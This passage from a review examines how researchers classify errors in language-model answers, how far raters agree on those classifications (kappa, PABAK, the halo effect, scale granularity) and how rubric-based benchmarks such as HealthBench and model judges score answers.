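Studies of more recent models still disagree about the most common error. In *From knowledge to judgment* (2026), nursing educators sorted 1,440 wrong answers that leading models gave on the Chinese nurse licensing exam. They attributed 43% to errors in clinical reasoning and 27% to setting the wrong priorities. *PhysElite* (2026) sorted 100 wrong answers by Claude Opus 4.6 to olympiad-level physics problems. Of these, 31% came from a wrong picture of the physical situation, 25% from misapplying a physical law, and only 18% from mistakes in algebra or symbols.

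The boundary between two categories can determine which error type is most common. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026) gave each of 100 errors by Gemini 3 Flash a single label. In 42 cases the model lacked or misstated necessary facts, in 38 it had the facts but combined them wrongly, and in 17 it failed to recognize which knowledge the question called for. The other three were formatting problems. Counting the 17 as retrieval errors gives 59 retrieval errors and 38 reasoning errors, while counting them as reasoning errors gives 42 retrieval errors and 55 reasoning errors.

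Other lists of error types leave out recall. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* (2026), a physician and a medical student sorted the errors of GPT-5 and three competitors on the Japanese medical exam into three patterns: choosing several options, misreading images and choosing the wrong priority. The study had no category for recall errors, so it couldn't measure how common they were.

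Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LabOPBench*, had two experts examine how Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged photographs and instrument readings from chemistry experiments. Misread or overlooked evidence made up 40.0% of the error labels. Another 35.8% were for a diagnosis or action that conflicted with the evidence or the scoring guide. This category is very wide, since almost any wrong answer conflicts with the scoring guide. In one example, a model advised filtering a mixture and analyzing only the clear liquid, when the chemist needed a sample that included the solids. The model may have reasoned badly or not known how to take such a sample.

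These percentages also leave out many errors. Of the 266 answers that fell short of full marks, 107 received no label because the experts could not identify a clear cause. The GPT-5 study of radiation oncology likewise set aside 64 of 140 wrong answers, whose explanations were missing or ambiguous. If some types of error are harder to recognize, the published percentages will be too low for those types.

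Few of the newer studies record both the cause and the severity of errors. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) does, for 17 models that had to gather patient information step by step. Of the 93 errors it reports in 1,008 evaluations, 29% were low severity, 60% medium and 11% high. The most common types were stopping the search too soon, settling on a diagnosis too early and clinging to a first impression. But the researchers adapted their error types from a list of doctors' thinking errors, so they were bound to find mostly faults of reasoning.

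### Which errors do experts miss without a list?

Martin-Boyle and colleagues started from experts' comments instead of a ready-made list of error types. Two scientists wrote 68 questions about papers they had published, and Mixtral, an older open model, answered them using document retrieval. The scientists and a model developer summarized each comment on the answers in short codes. This produced 49 codes, but only 20 came from both the scientists and the developer. The whole team then grouped the codes into 20 error patterns in seven categories: incorrect answers, hallucinations, incomplete answers, misinterpreted questions, failures to combine sources, formatting problems and system failures.

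Most of these categories describe what is wrong with the answer rather than why, and none is called "reasoning". That makes them easier to apply, but the cause of an error can belong to a different category from the symptom. For example, one scientist asked how a safety system helps during "nominal operation", although it only switches on in a crash. The model missed the contradiction. The researchers recorded the error as a misinterpreted question, but the scientist attributed it to missing background knowledge.

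Ten other scientists then tested the scheme on answers about their own papers. They first commented freely, then worked through 34 questions based on the scheme. The table shows how many reported certain errors at each stage. The second column seems to count only new findings.

| Error | Reading freely | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missing the main point | 8 | 1 |
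| Misinterpreting the question | 8 | 1 |
| Answering a different question | 1 | 2 |
| Inventing citation details | 1 | 8 |

The scientists noticed without help when an answer had misunderstood their work, but they rarely checked authors' names, dates and page numbers until they had the list to work through. Free comments therefore understate errors that take a deliberate check to find, as a model's invented facts often do. (The paper's text names only five scientists who found invented citations with the list, so the figure of eight may be too high.)

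The list always came second, so some of the new findings may be due to a second look at the same answers. The scientists also found the 34 questions tiring, which limits how much a designer can improve a rating form by making it longer.

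## Do raters agree on the type of error?

Counts of error types mean little if a second rater would have sorted the same answers differently. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, tried to measure one type of error across many models and found that the results depended largely on the measurement procedure.

Twelve models solved grade-school math word problems in eleven languages. A model judge, Claude Sonnet 5, graded 2,316 of their answers and looked for signs of three failures in each:

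- In "compositional collapse", the model notices a required part of the problem, such as a rate that changes partway through, and then drops or misuses it.
- In "reasoning drift", the early steps are right, but a later step introduces an error that spreads.
- In "format instability", the answer breaks a required layout.

Wrong answers with no sign of any of these went into a leftover category. Collapse is closest to a reasoning error, because the model evidently processed the detail, though perhaps not why it mattered.

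### How the order of the labels changes the totals

The judge could find several failures in one answer, but Beesetty's software gave each of the 1,546 wrong answers a single label. It checked for collapse first and stopped at the first match. Collapse was the most common label for all twelve models.

50.1% of the wrong answers showed signs of more than one failure, nearly always collapse and drift. When the software checked for drift first, drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the most common failure changed from collapse (50% of failures) to drift (77%).

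Across the six possible orders of the three checks, collapse's share ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. The width of that range follows from the overlap. A category that comes first gets every answer with any sign of it, while a category that comes last gets only the answers with no sign of anything else. Therefore

highest share − lowest share = share of answers in which the category overlaps with another

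Here the difference is 50.0 percentage points, which is almost the whole 50.1% overlap.

When raters give each wrong answer only one label, the order in which they check for error types can change the results. Among the 34 wrong answers in Liévin and colleagues' study, 29 had a reasoning error and 25 had a knowledge error. If raters checked for reasoning errors first, they would label 85% of the answers as reasoning errors. If they checked for knowledge errors first, they would label at most nine answers, or 26%, as reasoning errors.

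The order of the error types matters much less when few answers contain several errors. In Longwell and colleagues' study of cancer questions, only 4 of the 22 wrong answers did. Recall errors would get 18 labels if they came first in the order and 14 if they came last, and they would be the most common type either way.

### Two groups of people against a model judge

To check the judge's labels, Beesetty had a native speaker of each language read some of the answers, 179 in total. The speakers said whether the final answer was correct and, if it wasn't, whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it. They saw the reference answer but not the judge's verdict.

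On correctness, kappa between the speakers and the judge was 0.932. On collapse it was 0.093, barely above chance. These are the labels for the 142 answers that the speakers considered wrong:

| | Speaker: collapse | Speaker: no collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: collapse | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Judge: no collapse | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

They agreed on 72 of the 142 answers, or 50.7%, when chance alone would have given 45.7%.

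People could apply the category fairly consistently, but the judge applied it in some other way. To test whether the category was too vague, Beesetty had a different native speaker of each language label the same 142 answers. The new speakers found 21 of them unclear. On the other 121, kappa was 0.659 between the two groups of speakers and at most 0.094 between either group and the judge. Counting all the unclear answers as collapse would lower the agreement between the groups to 0.467, still far higher than their agreement with the judge.

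Most of the difference came from the instructions. The judge's definition covered details that the model had "noticed or invented", while the speakers' definition covered only noticed ones. The judge had to search every answer for every failure, which made it more likely to find one, whereas the speakers answered a single yes-or-no question. The speakers also had an example to guide them, and only the judge was explicitly told to compare answers with the reference.

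When Beesetty gave the same model the speakers' instructions word for word, the model's kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636. Both figures cover the 106 answers to which the model and both groups gave a definite label. The model's kappa with its own earlier labels was only 0.197. The experiment changed all four things at once, so it can't show which mattered most.

A second model judge would not have exposed the problem, because two models can apply the instructions in the same way while people apply them differently. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the original instructions, had a kappa of 0.348 with the first judge but at most 0.090 with either group of speakers.

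The disagreements also led Beesetty to a translation error in the test. One problem asks what percentage of some puppies have spots. The English text says that a character's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots. Models that reasoned correctly from the translated text reached 11%, but the reference answer was 89%. The judge found collapse in 27 of the 32 Bengali and Chinese answers to this problem, while the two groups of speakers found it in 4 and 8. The apparent reasoning failures on this problem were largely due to the translation error.

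When the round of problems that contained this mistake is excluded, the judge found collapse in 56.5% of the wrong answers and the first group of speakers found it in 48.2%. Despite these close totals, kappa was only 0.180, because the judge and the speakers often flagged different answers. Similar totals are therefore poor evidence that two raters agree.

These findings come from a narrow study in which the problems were variations on eight basic structures and the raters checked only one error category. The sample contained extra answers that the judge had flagged, so its percentages don't apply to the models' answers in general. The speakers were not chosen as experts, and both groups were given the same example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading. Still, the instructions had a large effect, which is a good reason to distrust error counts from a judge whose ratings nobody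 has compared with people's.

### How well do experts agree?

The kappa of 0.932 for correctness is an unfair standard for error categories, because the speakers only had to compare a number with a reference. Correctness is harder to judge in free-text medical answers. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) reports mean kappas of 0.555 to 0.656 between physicians who judged only whether answers were correct. Compared with those values, a kappa of about 0.66 for an error category is respectable.

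Experts sometimes agree much more closely. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.859 for sorting 928 wrong diagnoses into five causes. Raters disagreed on 77 of the cases and settled them by discussion. This is good evidence that people can sort errors by cause consistently, but it doesn't show that they found the true causes.

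Agreement also varies between error categories within the same study. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) compares a physician's yes-or-no flags with those of a model judge on 500 medical answers. Kappa was 0.76 for errors stated with confidence, 0.60 for self-contradictions and 0.44 for misread clues, the lowest of the six flags. The physicians in Jin and colleagues' study also agreed least on image comprehension. Perhaps comprehension errors are harder to agree on because a rater has to infer how the model interpreted its input, whereas a false statement appears in the answer itself. Two studies, one of them about images, are not enough to establish this.

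*Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that an overall agreement figure can hide differences between error types. Two people who labelled answers using its list of failures agreed with a kappa of 0.906. Two model judges labelled 600 answers and agreed on 71.3% of them, but they agreed on 90.3% of the answers in the "no failure" category and on none in a category for early errors that spread unnoticed.

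Kappa can also be high because the raters started from the same suggested labels. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), pairs of physicians marked which steps of a medical argument were wrong, with a kappa of 0.691 across 5,763 steps. But they were reviewing error labels that software had suggested, and they could accept those labels as they were. Two physicians who trusted the software too much would have agreed with each other, so physicians working without suggestions might well agree less.

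### Why rare errors have low kappas

Suppose two experts check 100 answers for reasoning errors. They both find 91 clean and flag the same one. Each also flags four that the other considers clean. They agree on 92% of the answers, but on only one of the nine that either expert flagged.

But each expert flags only 5 answers in 100, so chance agreement is already 90.5% and kappa is only about 0.16. If errors were common, the same raw agreement would give a very different result:

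| | Errors rare | Errors common |
|---|---|---|
| Both experts flag the answer | 1 | 46 |
| Neither flags it | 91 | 46 |
| Only one flags it | 8 | 8 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Chance agreement | 90.5% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.16 | 0.84 |

When an error type is rare, raters would agree on most answers by chance alone, so a few disagreements can bring kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, close to zero. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of coding agents, kappa between a model judge and human annotators was 0.85 for one type of violation but slightly below zero for two rare types.

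Some researchers treat such low values as a flaw in kappa. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) gives raw agreement as well, while *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) leaves kappa out and uses measures that depend less on how common a label is. One of these is PABAK, short for prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa. It sets chance agreement at 50%, whatever the raters do:

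PABAK = 2 × Po − 1

PABAK is 0.84 in both columns of the table, which seems too high for rare errors. Of the nine answers that at least one expert flagged, the experts agreed on only one, so the low kappa is justified. That disagreement should worry anyone who wants to know whether experts can recognize a reasoning error, and their agreement on the 91 answers no one flagged offers little reassurance.

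Kappa's main weakness for rare errors is instability. If the experts had both flagged two of the eight disputed answers, kappa would have been 0.47 instead of 0.16. The remedy is to collect more answers that contain the error rather than switch to a measure that gives a higher value. Rarity does not explain Beesetty's result, since raw agreement on collapse was only 50.7% and PABAK was 0.014.

### Two clinicians and 35 cases

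*MamaReason* (Adewuyi, Adepoju and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard real ratings can be to interpret. Two clinicians reviewed a model's reasoning about maternal and child health in 35 cases. The sample deliberately included many failures, and an automatic grader had marked the diagnosis wrong in 25 of the cases. The clinicians could see the grader's verdict.

| Flag | Clinician 1 | Clinician 2 | Both | Cases on which they agreed | Kappa |
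|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overthinking | 15 | 12 | 7 | 22 | 0.222 |
| Underthinking | 13 | 3 | 1 | 21 | −0.017 |
| Reasoning inconsistent with answer | 9 | 1 | 0 | 25 | −0.054 |
| Misweighted finding | 4 | 1 | 0 | 30 | −0.048 |
| Missed critical information | 3 | 1 | 0 | 31 | −0.045 |
| Hallucinated finding | 2 | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0.000 |

For missed critical information, the clinicians agreed on 31 of the 35 cases (89%), but kappa was slightly negative because chance agreement was also 89%. The first clinician flagged three cases and the second flagged one different case. If that case had been one of the first clinician's three, kappa would have been 0.48. The second clinician never flagged a hallucinated finding, and kappa is always zero when one rater gives every case the same label. The kappas for the three rarest flags are therefore almost no evidence of whether clinicians can recognize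 these errors.

Rarity is a much weaker explanation for disagreement on the other flags. The first clinician found underthinking in 13 cases and the second in only 3, so they evidently had different thresholds for it. Both clinicians flagged overthinking in only 7 of the 20 cases where either did, even though it was common and had a precise definition: at least three passes through the possible diagnoses that added no new information, with a quotation as evidence.

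The two clinicians also disagreed about overall quality. On a five-point scale of clinical acceptability, they gave the same rating in 15 of the 35 cases, with a weighted kappa of 0.203. This makes it less likely that the error types alone caused the disagreement over error type. The clinicians may have had different standards, and 35 cases from one pair of raters can't show how well clinicians in general would agree.

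### The halo effect

Two raters can also agree on every axis without telling the axes apart, if an overall impression drives their ratings. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described this halo effect in 1920. Army officers had rated their men on separate qualities, such as intelligence and physique, and the ratings were too closely correlated to be believable.

High correlations between axes don't prove a halo effect, because skills may truly fail together. A simple model shows why one rater's scores can't settle the question. Suppose that each score is the sum of the true quality on that axis (with variance 1), the rater's general impression of the answer (with variance *h*) and random error (with variance 0.5). The impression adds the same amount to every axis and is unrelated to the true qualities. If the true qualities on two axes correlate at ρ, then

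correlation between the two ratings = (ρ + *h*) / (1.5 + *h*)

The correlation is 0.5 both when the skills are closely related (ρ = 0.75) with no halo and when they are unrelated with a strong halo (*h* = 1.5).

Researchers can separate these cases by correlating one expert's recall scores with a second expert's reasoning scores. If the two experts form their impressions independently, this correlation is ρ / (1.5 + *h*), which is 0.5 for the related skills and zero for the pure halo. The method fails if the same thing, such as fluent writing, impresses both experts.

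Most of the medical studies can't use this method because only one expert rated each answer. Mwaniki and colleagues, whose physicians worked in pairs, presumably have the data for it, but readers can't settle the question from the published averages. Researchers rarely publish correlations between axes when experts rate model answers.

The closest available figure comes from general ratings of chatbot replies. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that human ratings of correctness and overall helpfulness in the HelpSteer2 collection correlate at 0.94. Two ratings this closely correlated carry little separate information. But the correlation need not come from a halo effect, since a wrong answer is usually unhelpful.

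### An audit of model judges that grade essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tried to separate the halo effect from real correlation in the scores of language-model judges. Twelve judges scored 977 Portuguese essays by Brazilian students on five qualities, three times each. A statistical model predicted each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and how hard it was to score well on that quality. The study focused on the part of each score that this model did not predict.

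If an essay is good, most judges will score it highly, and the prediction will allow for that. If one judge's scores for the essay exceed the prediction on grammar, argument and everything else, that judge probably had an unusually favorable impression of it. Sunkavalli therefore measured halo as the average correlation between the parts of the scores that the prediction didn't explain. Across judges, the correlations between qualities ranged from 0.48 to 0.79 before this adjustment and from 0.15 to 0.49 (mean 0.26) after it. Real differences between essays thus accounted for much of the original correlation, but not all of it.

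The comparison with human raters gave contradictory results. The planned analysis compared the judges' mean of 0.26 with 0.15 for trained people who had scored different essays, in English, with a different rubric. That suggested a stronger halo effect in the models. Sunkavalli then had the judges score two sets of the English essays on the same qualities as the people and analyzed all the scores together:

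| | Model judges, median | Model judges, range | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Essay set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

Once the prediction also drew on the judges' scores, the people showed more halo than most of the judges. This change raised their halo values from between 0.00 and 0.26 to between 0.36 and 0.59, even though the essays and the scores they gave were the same. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved, which seems right. The measure is useful for comparing raters within one analysis, but it would be a mistake to compare halo values from different studies. Student essays are also quite unlike medical answers, so the audit provides little evidence of how strong the effect is in experts who rate models.

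### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Psychologists have long recommended rating one quality at a time to reduce the halo effect. Sunkavalli tested this with six inexpensive model judges and 125 essays. When the judges scored each quality in a separate request, the halo value fell for five of the six, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16.

Reducing the halo effect does not necessarily make ratings more accurate. Rao and Callison-Burch compared judging a whole rubric at once with using separate requests for its criteria, testing three model judges on nine sets of texts that people had already rated. Judging the whole rubric at once matched the human ratings slightly more often, by 0.3 to 1.5 percentage points. The gains were concentrated in one set of essays by language learners, and without it no judge showed a clear difference. Separate requests also cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much.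 The difference may be small partly because the human ratings also contain a halo effect, so avoiding it would not bring a judge's ratings closer to them.

Both tests used model judges. For experts to rate one axis at a time, a study would need either to have each expert reread every answer several times or to use different experts for different axes. Rating one axis at a time may be worth trying with experts on a small sample, to see whether the correlations between axes fall.

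Allowing several labels per answer removes the dependence on order that Beesetty found, but raters can still miss errors. *From Scores to Steps* (2025), a study of medical calculations, had annotators mark every error type that applied, and notes that people often settle on the most noticeable one. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each type is probably safer, because raters then have to consider them all.

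The most striking evidence favors shared definitions and examples. Beesetty's judge went from 0.147 to 0.636 when given the speakers' instructions. But careful instructions are not always enough. Roy and colleagues revised theirs several times with two recent medical graduates and again after a trial run with other raters, yet their annotators still often disagreed. Examples can also teach all raters the same mistake, which measuring agreement won't detect. Detecting it requires errors with a known cause, such as ones planted by researchers.

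Raters also commonly resolve disagreements by discussing them. In *Benchmarking large language models on the United States medical licensing examination*, seven researchers independently sorted wrong answers into conceptual misunderstandings, misinterpretations and reasoning errors, then discussed their disagreements and took a majority vote. This gives every answer a final label but doesn't show how close the vote was. Readers also need to know how much the raters agreed before the discussion, because that indicates how different the results might be with another panel.

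The easiest remedy is to publish a table of how often each pair of error types occurred together. This requires no new ratings, and it lets readers work out how far the totals depend on the order of the labels. Researchers should also publish the counts behind each kappa. Adewuyi and colleagues did, so readers can see that their kappa of −0.045 for missed critical information is based on only four flags.

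## Do finer scales make raters agree less?

Another way to get raters to agree is to give them fewer options. A yes-or-no item is quick to answer, and the same expert will probably answer it the same way a month later. But reducing a graded scale to two categories can lose as much information as discarding a third or more of the answers.

Ratings can be finer in two ways. The scale can have more levels, such as five grades instead of yes or no. Each rating can also cover less, such as one sentence instead of a whole answer, or one narrow criterion instead of general quality. A designer can make either change without the other, and the two changes can affect agreement quite differently.

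### More levels on the scale

Merging two levels of a scale can raise raw agreement or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it. If 4 and 5 become one category, two raters who both gave a 4 still agree, and a rater who gave a 4 now also agrees with one who gave a 5.

Finer scales can lower agreement substantially. In *ChatGPT-4 for addressing patient-centred frequently asked questions in age-related macular degeneration*, Wang, Ie and colleagues (2025) had ten eye-care experts rate answers to 37 questions about the disease on five-point scales for coherency, factuality, comprehensiveness and safety. Kappa ranged from 0.351 for factuality to 0.409 for coherency. When the researchers merged the same ratings into "disagree", "neither" and "agree", kappa ranged from 0.560 for comprehensiveness to 0.831 for coherency. The most common score was 4, so many of the disagreements were presumably between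 "agree" and "strongly agree", and merging removed those disagreements.

But kappa does not always rise. Suppose two experts grade 100 answers as excellent, good or poor. They agree that 44 are excellent, 44 are good and 2 are poor. Each expert also grades five answers as poor that the other grades as good.

| | Three levels | "Excellent" and "good" merged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
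| Chance agreement | 44% | 87% |
| Kappa | 0.82 | 0.23 |

These experts can tell excellent answers from good ones but disagree about which answers are poor. Merging "excellent" and "good" discards a distinction they make well, and they would still disagree about what is poor. Using fewer levels helps only if the merged levels are ones that raters confuse.

Studies outside AI give some support for using fewer levels. In *Classification of speech nasality of individuals with cleft lip and palate*, students who judged some recordings twice repeated their own rating 72% of the time on a three-point scale and 54% of the time on a four-point scale. Random guessing would give 33% and 25%, so chance explains at most 8 points of the 18-percentage-point difference.

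*Measuring Seclusion in Psychiatric Intensive Care* reports that pairs of clinical staff reached acceptable agreement on most of a psychiatric checklist's yes-or-no items but not on its graded ones. The checklist's designers then changed the graded items to yes-or-no. But the two sets of items covered different things, so the number of levels may not explain the difference in agreement.

Some evidence also favors more levels. *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales* reports that a questionnaire's reliability rose from 0.64–0.67 with four points to 0.72–0.82 with eleven. Reliability here means the share of variation in the scores that reflects real differences rather than error. It can rise while exact agreement falls, because a 7 and an 8 out of eleven don't match but are nearly the same rating. However, the respondents were rating themselves, which is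 unlike judging a medical answer. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026) reviews earlier research on human ratings and finds it inconclusive on whether more points are better.

The results may be mixed partly because raters are more reliable in some parts of a scale than in others. *Asymmetrical reliability of the Alda score favours a dichotomous representation* examined a clinical score for how well patients respond to lithium. The two-level version was more robust to disagreement between raters, probably because of this uneven reliability. If experts agree on which answers are unacceptable but not on how good the acceptable ones are, the extra grades at the top may add more noise than information.

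Researchers can also keep the grades and average several raters. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three raters scored answers about back surgery. The reliability of a single rater's accuracy scores was only 0.250, but that of the three-rater average was 0.500. This matches a standard formula for the average of *k* interchangeable raters who each have reliability *r*:

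reliability of the average = *k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

By the same formula, a reliability of 0.80 would take 12 raters. Few studies of model answers can afford 12 experts per answer.

### Smaller pieces of text

Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested the other meaning of "finer" in *CQA-EVAL* (originally titled *LongQAEval*). They took 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app and collected three answers to each, from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, for a total of 300 question-answer pairs. Two groups of three physicians each rated half of the pairs.

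Each physician rated whole answers in some sessions and single sentences in others. In the sentence sessions, the form highlighted one sentence at a time, up to six per answer, and the physician judged it in the context of the whole answer. Both forms used five-point scales for correctness, relevance and whether the text communicated risks. The researchers then merged the five points into three. They also turned the sentence ratings into a yes-or-no verdict on the answer, in which one incorrect sentence made the whole answer incorrect, while one relevant sentence was enough to make it relevant. This gave two agreement figures for the sentence form:

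| Axis | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Raters agreed more about correctness but less about relevance when they rated single sentences instead of whole answers. For risks, the gain in agreement depended so much on the scoring method that Bologna and colleagues drew no conclusion. They explain the difference by saying that a rater can check a factual claim within one sentence, while relevance depends on several sentences together. A missing warning isn't in any sentence, so it is hard to rate whether raters score sentences or whole answers.

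This explanation is plausible, but the measure of agreement may also have contributed. The study used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance agreement depends only on the number of categories. With two categories, it equals PABAK, so it can be high simply because nearly all the ratings are the same.

Averaged over the three sources, correctness scores were about 0.88 out of 1 for whole answers and 0.97 for sentences. Relevance scores went the other way, from 0.85 to 0.72. Suppose that two raters said "yes" at these rates but chose the answers at random. On a yes-or-no scale, Randolph's kappa would be:

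| Axis | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.49 | 0.19 |

The random raters show the same pattern as the physicians. The calculation is rough, because an average score is not exactly a share of "yes" ratings. Still, some of the gain on correctness may have come from nearly every sentence being correct, rather than from better judgement.

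Rating each sentence separately did change which answers looked best. Physicians' answers scored 0.78 for correctness when rated whole but 0.99 when rated by sentence. The models' answers were longer, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook length for quality when they judged whole answers. If all the raters made this mistake, a kind of halo effect, it would have raised their agreement while making their ratings less accurate.

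Rating an answer sentence by sentence took an average of 460 seconds, compared with 239 seconds for rating it as a whole. Rating only three of the six sentences would take about as long as rating the whole answer, and the researchers found that the resulting scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the six-sentence scores.

That correlation is high partly because the three sentences are half of the six. It would be about 0.71 even if the ratings of different sentences in an answer were unrelated. A sample of sentences may be good enough to compare models over many answers, but it is a poor way to find errors. If one sentence in an eight-sentence answer is wrong, a random sample of three will include it only 38% of the time. Raters who judge sentences separately may also miss errors that involve more than one sentence, such as two conflicting doses.

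### Many narrow criteria, one graded score

A compromise is to ask many narrow yes-or-no questions and add up the answers. Each judgement stays simple, but the total can take many values.

The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations, each ending with a user's message that a model must answer. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for it, with a median of 11 per conversation. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, describe the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and an answer gets all of a criterion's points if it meets it and none if it doesn't. Meeting a criterion with negative points means making the mistake it describes. The score is

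score = points earned / sum of all positive points

In one of their examples, a patient with hemophilia is bleeding into a joint. Treatment has not stopped the bleeding, and the patient's blood pressure is falling. The answer came from the team's own medical assistant:

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No | 0 |
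| Fails to tell the user to call for emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids to support blood pressure | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Recommends a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | No | 0 |

The answer earned −3 of a possible 25 points, or −0.12, which Ravichandran and colleagues raise to 0, as they do all negative scores. If it had opened by telling the user to call for help, it would have earned 17 points and scored 0.68. That one sentence adds 20 points because two criteria cover the same omission. Physicians can therefore use the weights to build severity into the score.

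The total score doesn't show the type of error. HealthBench labels each criterion with an axis: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality or instruction following. HealthBench can therefore report a score for each axis, but no axis separates a wrong fact from a bad inference.

Raters also disagree when the format is yes-or-no. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analyzed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians applying 34 widely used criteria to models' answers. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They judged the criteria met 77% of the time, so two physicians would disagree about 35% of the time by chance alone. This implies a kappa of only about 0.38.

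Differences between physicians, such as how strict or lenient they were, explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements. Differences between criteria explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% came from the particular case and random error. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a conversation lacked context or had ambiguous wording as when it had no uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Supplying the missing details might therefore improve agreement a little, though these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

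Raters can agree much better when the criteria leave less to judge. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), two reviewers marked answers to Brazilian university entrance exams against yes-or-no criteria and agreed with a kappa of 0.820 over 200 judgements. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which splitting graded ratings into narrow yes-or-no criteria significantly improved agreement between raters. The study reduced the number of levels and narrowed the criteria at the same time, so it can't show which change helped.

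### Criteria labelled by category

A checklist might show the type of error as well as its severity if each criterion has a suitable label. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) tried something similar in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*. Clinicians wrote five difficult cases and 184 criteria, each with a weight from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical) and one or more categories. Experts then marked the answers of three models, which newer versions have since replaced.

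| Category | Criteria | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT 5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 123 | 28.5% | 30.9% | 42.3% |
| Safety | 67 | 38.8% | 40.3% | 44.8% |
| Instruction following | 8 | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Style | 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The models met 80–90% of the trivial criteria but only 32–42% of the critical ones.

The low percentages partly reflect how the researchers chose the cases. They kept a case only if the three models' average score was below 0.60. About two thirds of the criteria were labelled as reasoning, so a case was unlikely to qualify unless the models failed many of those. Only five criteria covered style, so failing them could barely affect the average. The results therefore don't show how often these models fail at reasoning on ordinary medical questions.

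All three models failed 55 of the 108 critical criteria (51%), but 33 of those 55 came from a single case about a pregnant woman with asthma and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure. Without that case, all three failed 22 of 70 (31%).

The categories describe what a good answer should contain, so they don't identify why a model left something out. In one case, a combination of three common drugs had caused a patient's kidneys to fail, and the kidney failure was also slowing the body's removal of aspirin-like drugs. No model made the connection, but a model may have either failed to combine these facts or lacked one of them. In another case, every model overlooked a falling blood marker that was evidence against its diagnosis. Ismail and colleagues describe this as a failure to combine contradictory evidence, although a model that misread the trend would have failed the same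 criterion. There is no category for recall, so "reasoning" probably includes many retrieval errors.

Each criterion has only one expert label, so the study can't show whether experts would agree with each other. The three model judges matched the experts on 92.8–94.6% of 552 judgements. But when at least two judges disagreed with an expert, the researchers asked the expert to reconsider, which may have raised these figures.

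### What about model judges?

Research on rating scales now often uses model judges, because they can rate thousands of answers on several scales at little cost. Three studies from 2026 seem to point in different directions. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found better agreement with two levels than with four. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a study from the research organization RAND, found that a single rubric usually beat separate judgements of narrower items. They changed different things:

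| Study | What the researchers varied | What the judges rated | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Range: 0–5, 0–10 or 0–100 | Items from six general tests | 12 graduate students |
| Yu and colleagues | Levels: two or four | Relevance of passages to a search query | Search assessors |
| Dev and colleagues | One rubric or several narrow judgements | Essays, biology tasks and replies to harmful requests | Mostly experts |

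Li and colleagues compared six models with the students on 150 items. They measured agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores match exactly. It was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100, so agreement did not fall steadily as the range widened. The 0–5 scale was not necessarily coarser than the others, because raters could use fractions such as 3.7, and the study had no yes-or-no scale. The study shows that the choice of numbers can affect a model's scores, but not how many levels are best.

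Yu and colleagues had four small open models label passages on two scales, either as relevant or not, or from 0 to 3. Agreement with the human labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.16 to 0.42 with two levels and from 0.09 to 0.24 with four. Some of this drop comes from how ordinary kappa counts errors. It treats a rating that is one level off the same as one that is three levels off, and the models often rated irrelevant passages as slightly or moderately relevant but rarely as perfectly relevant.

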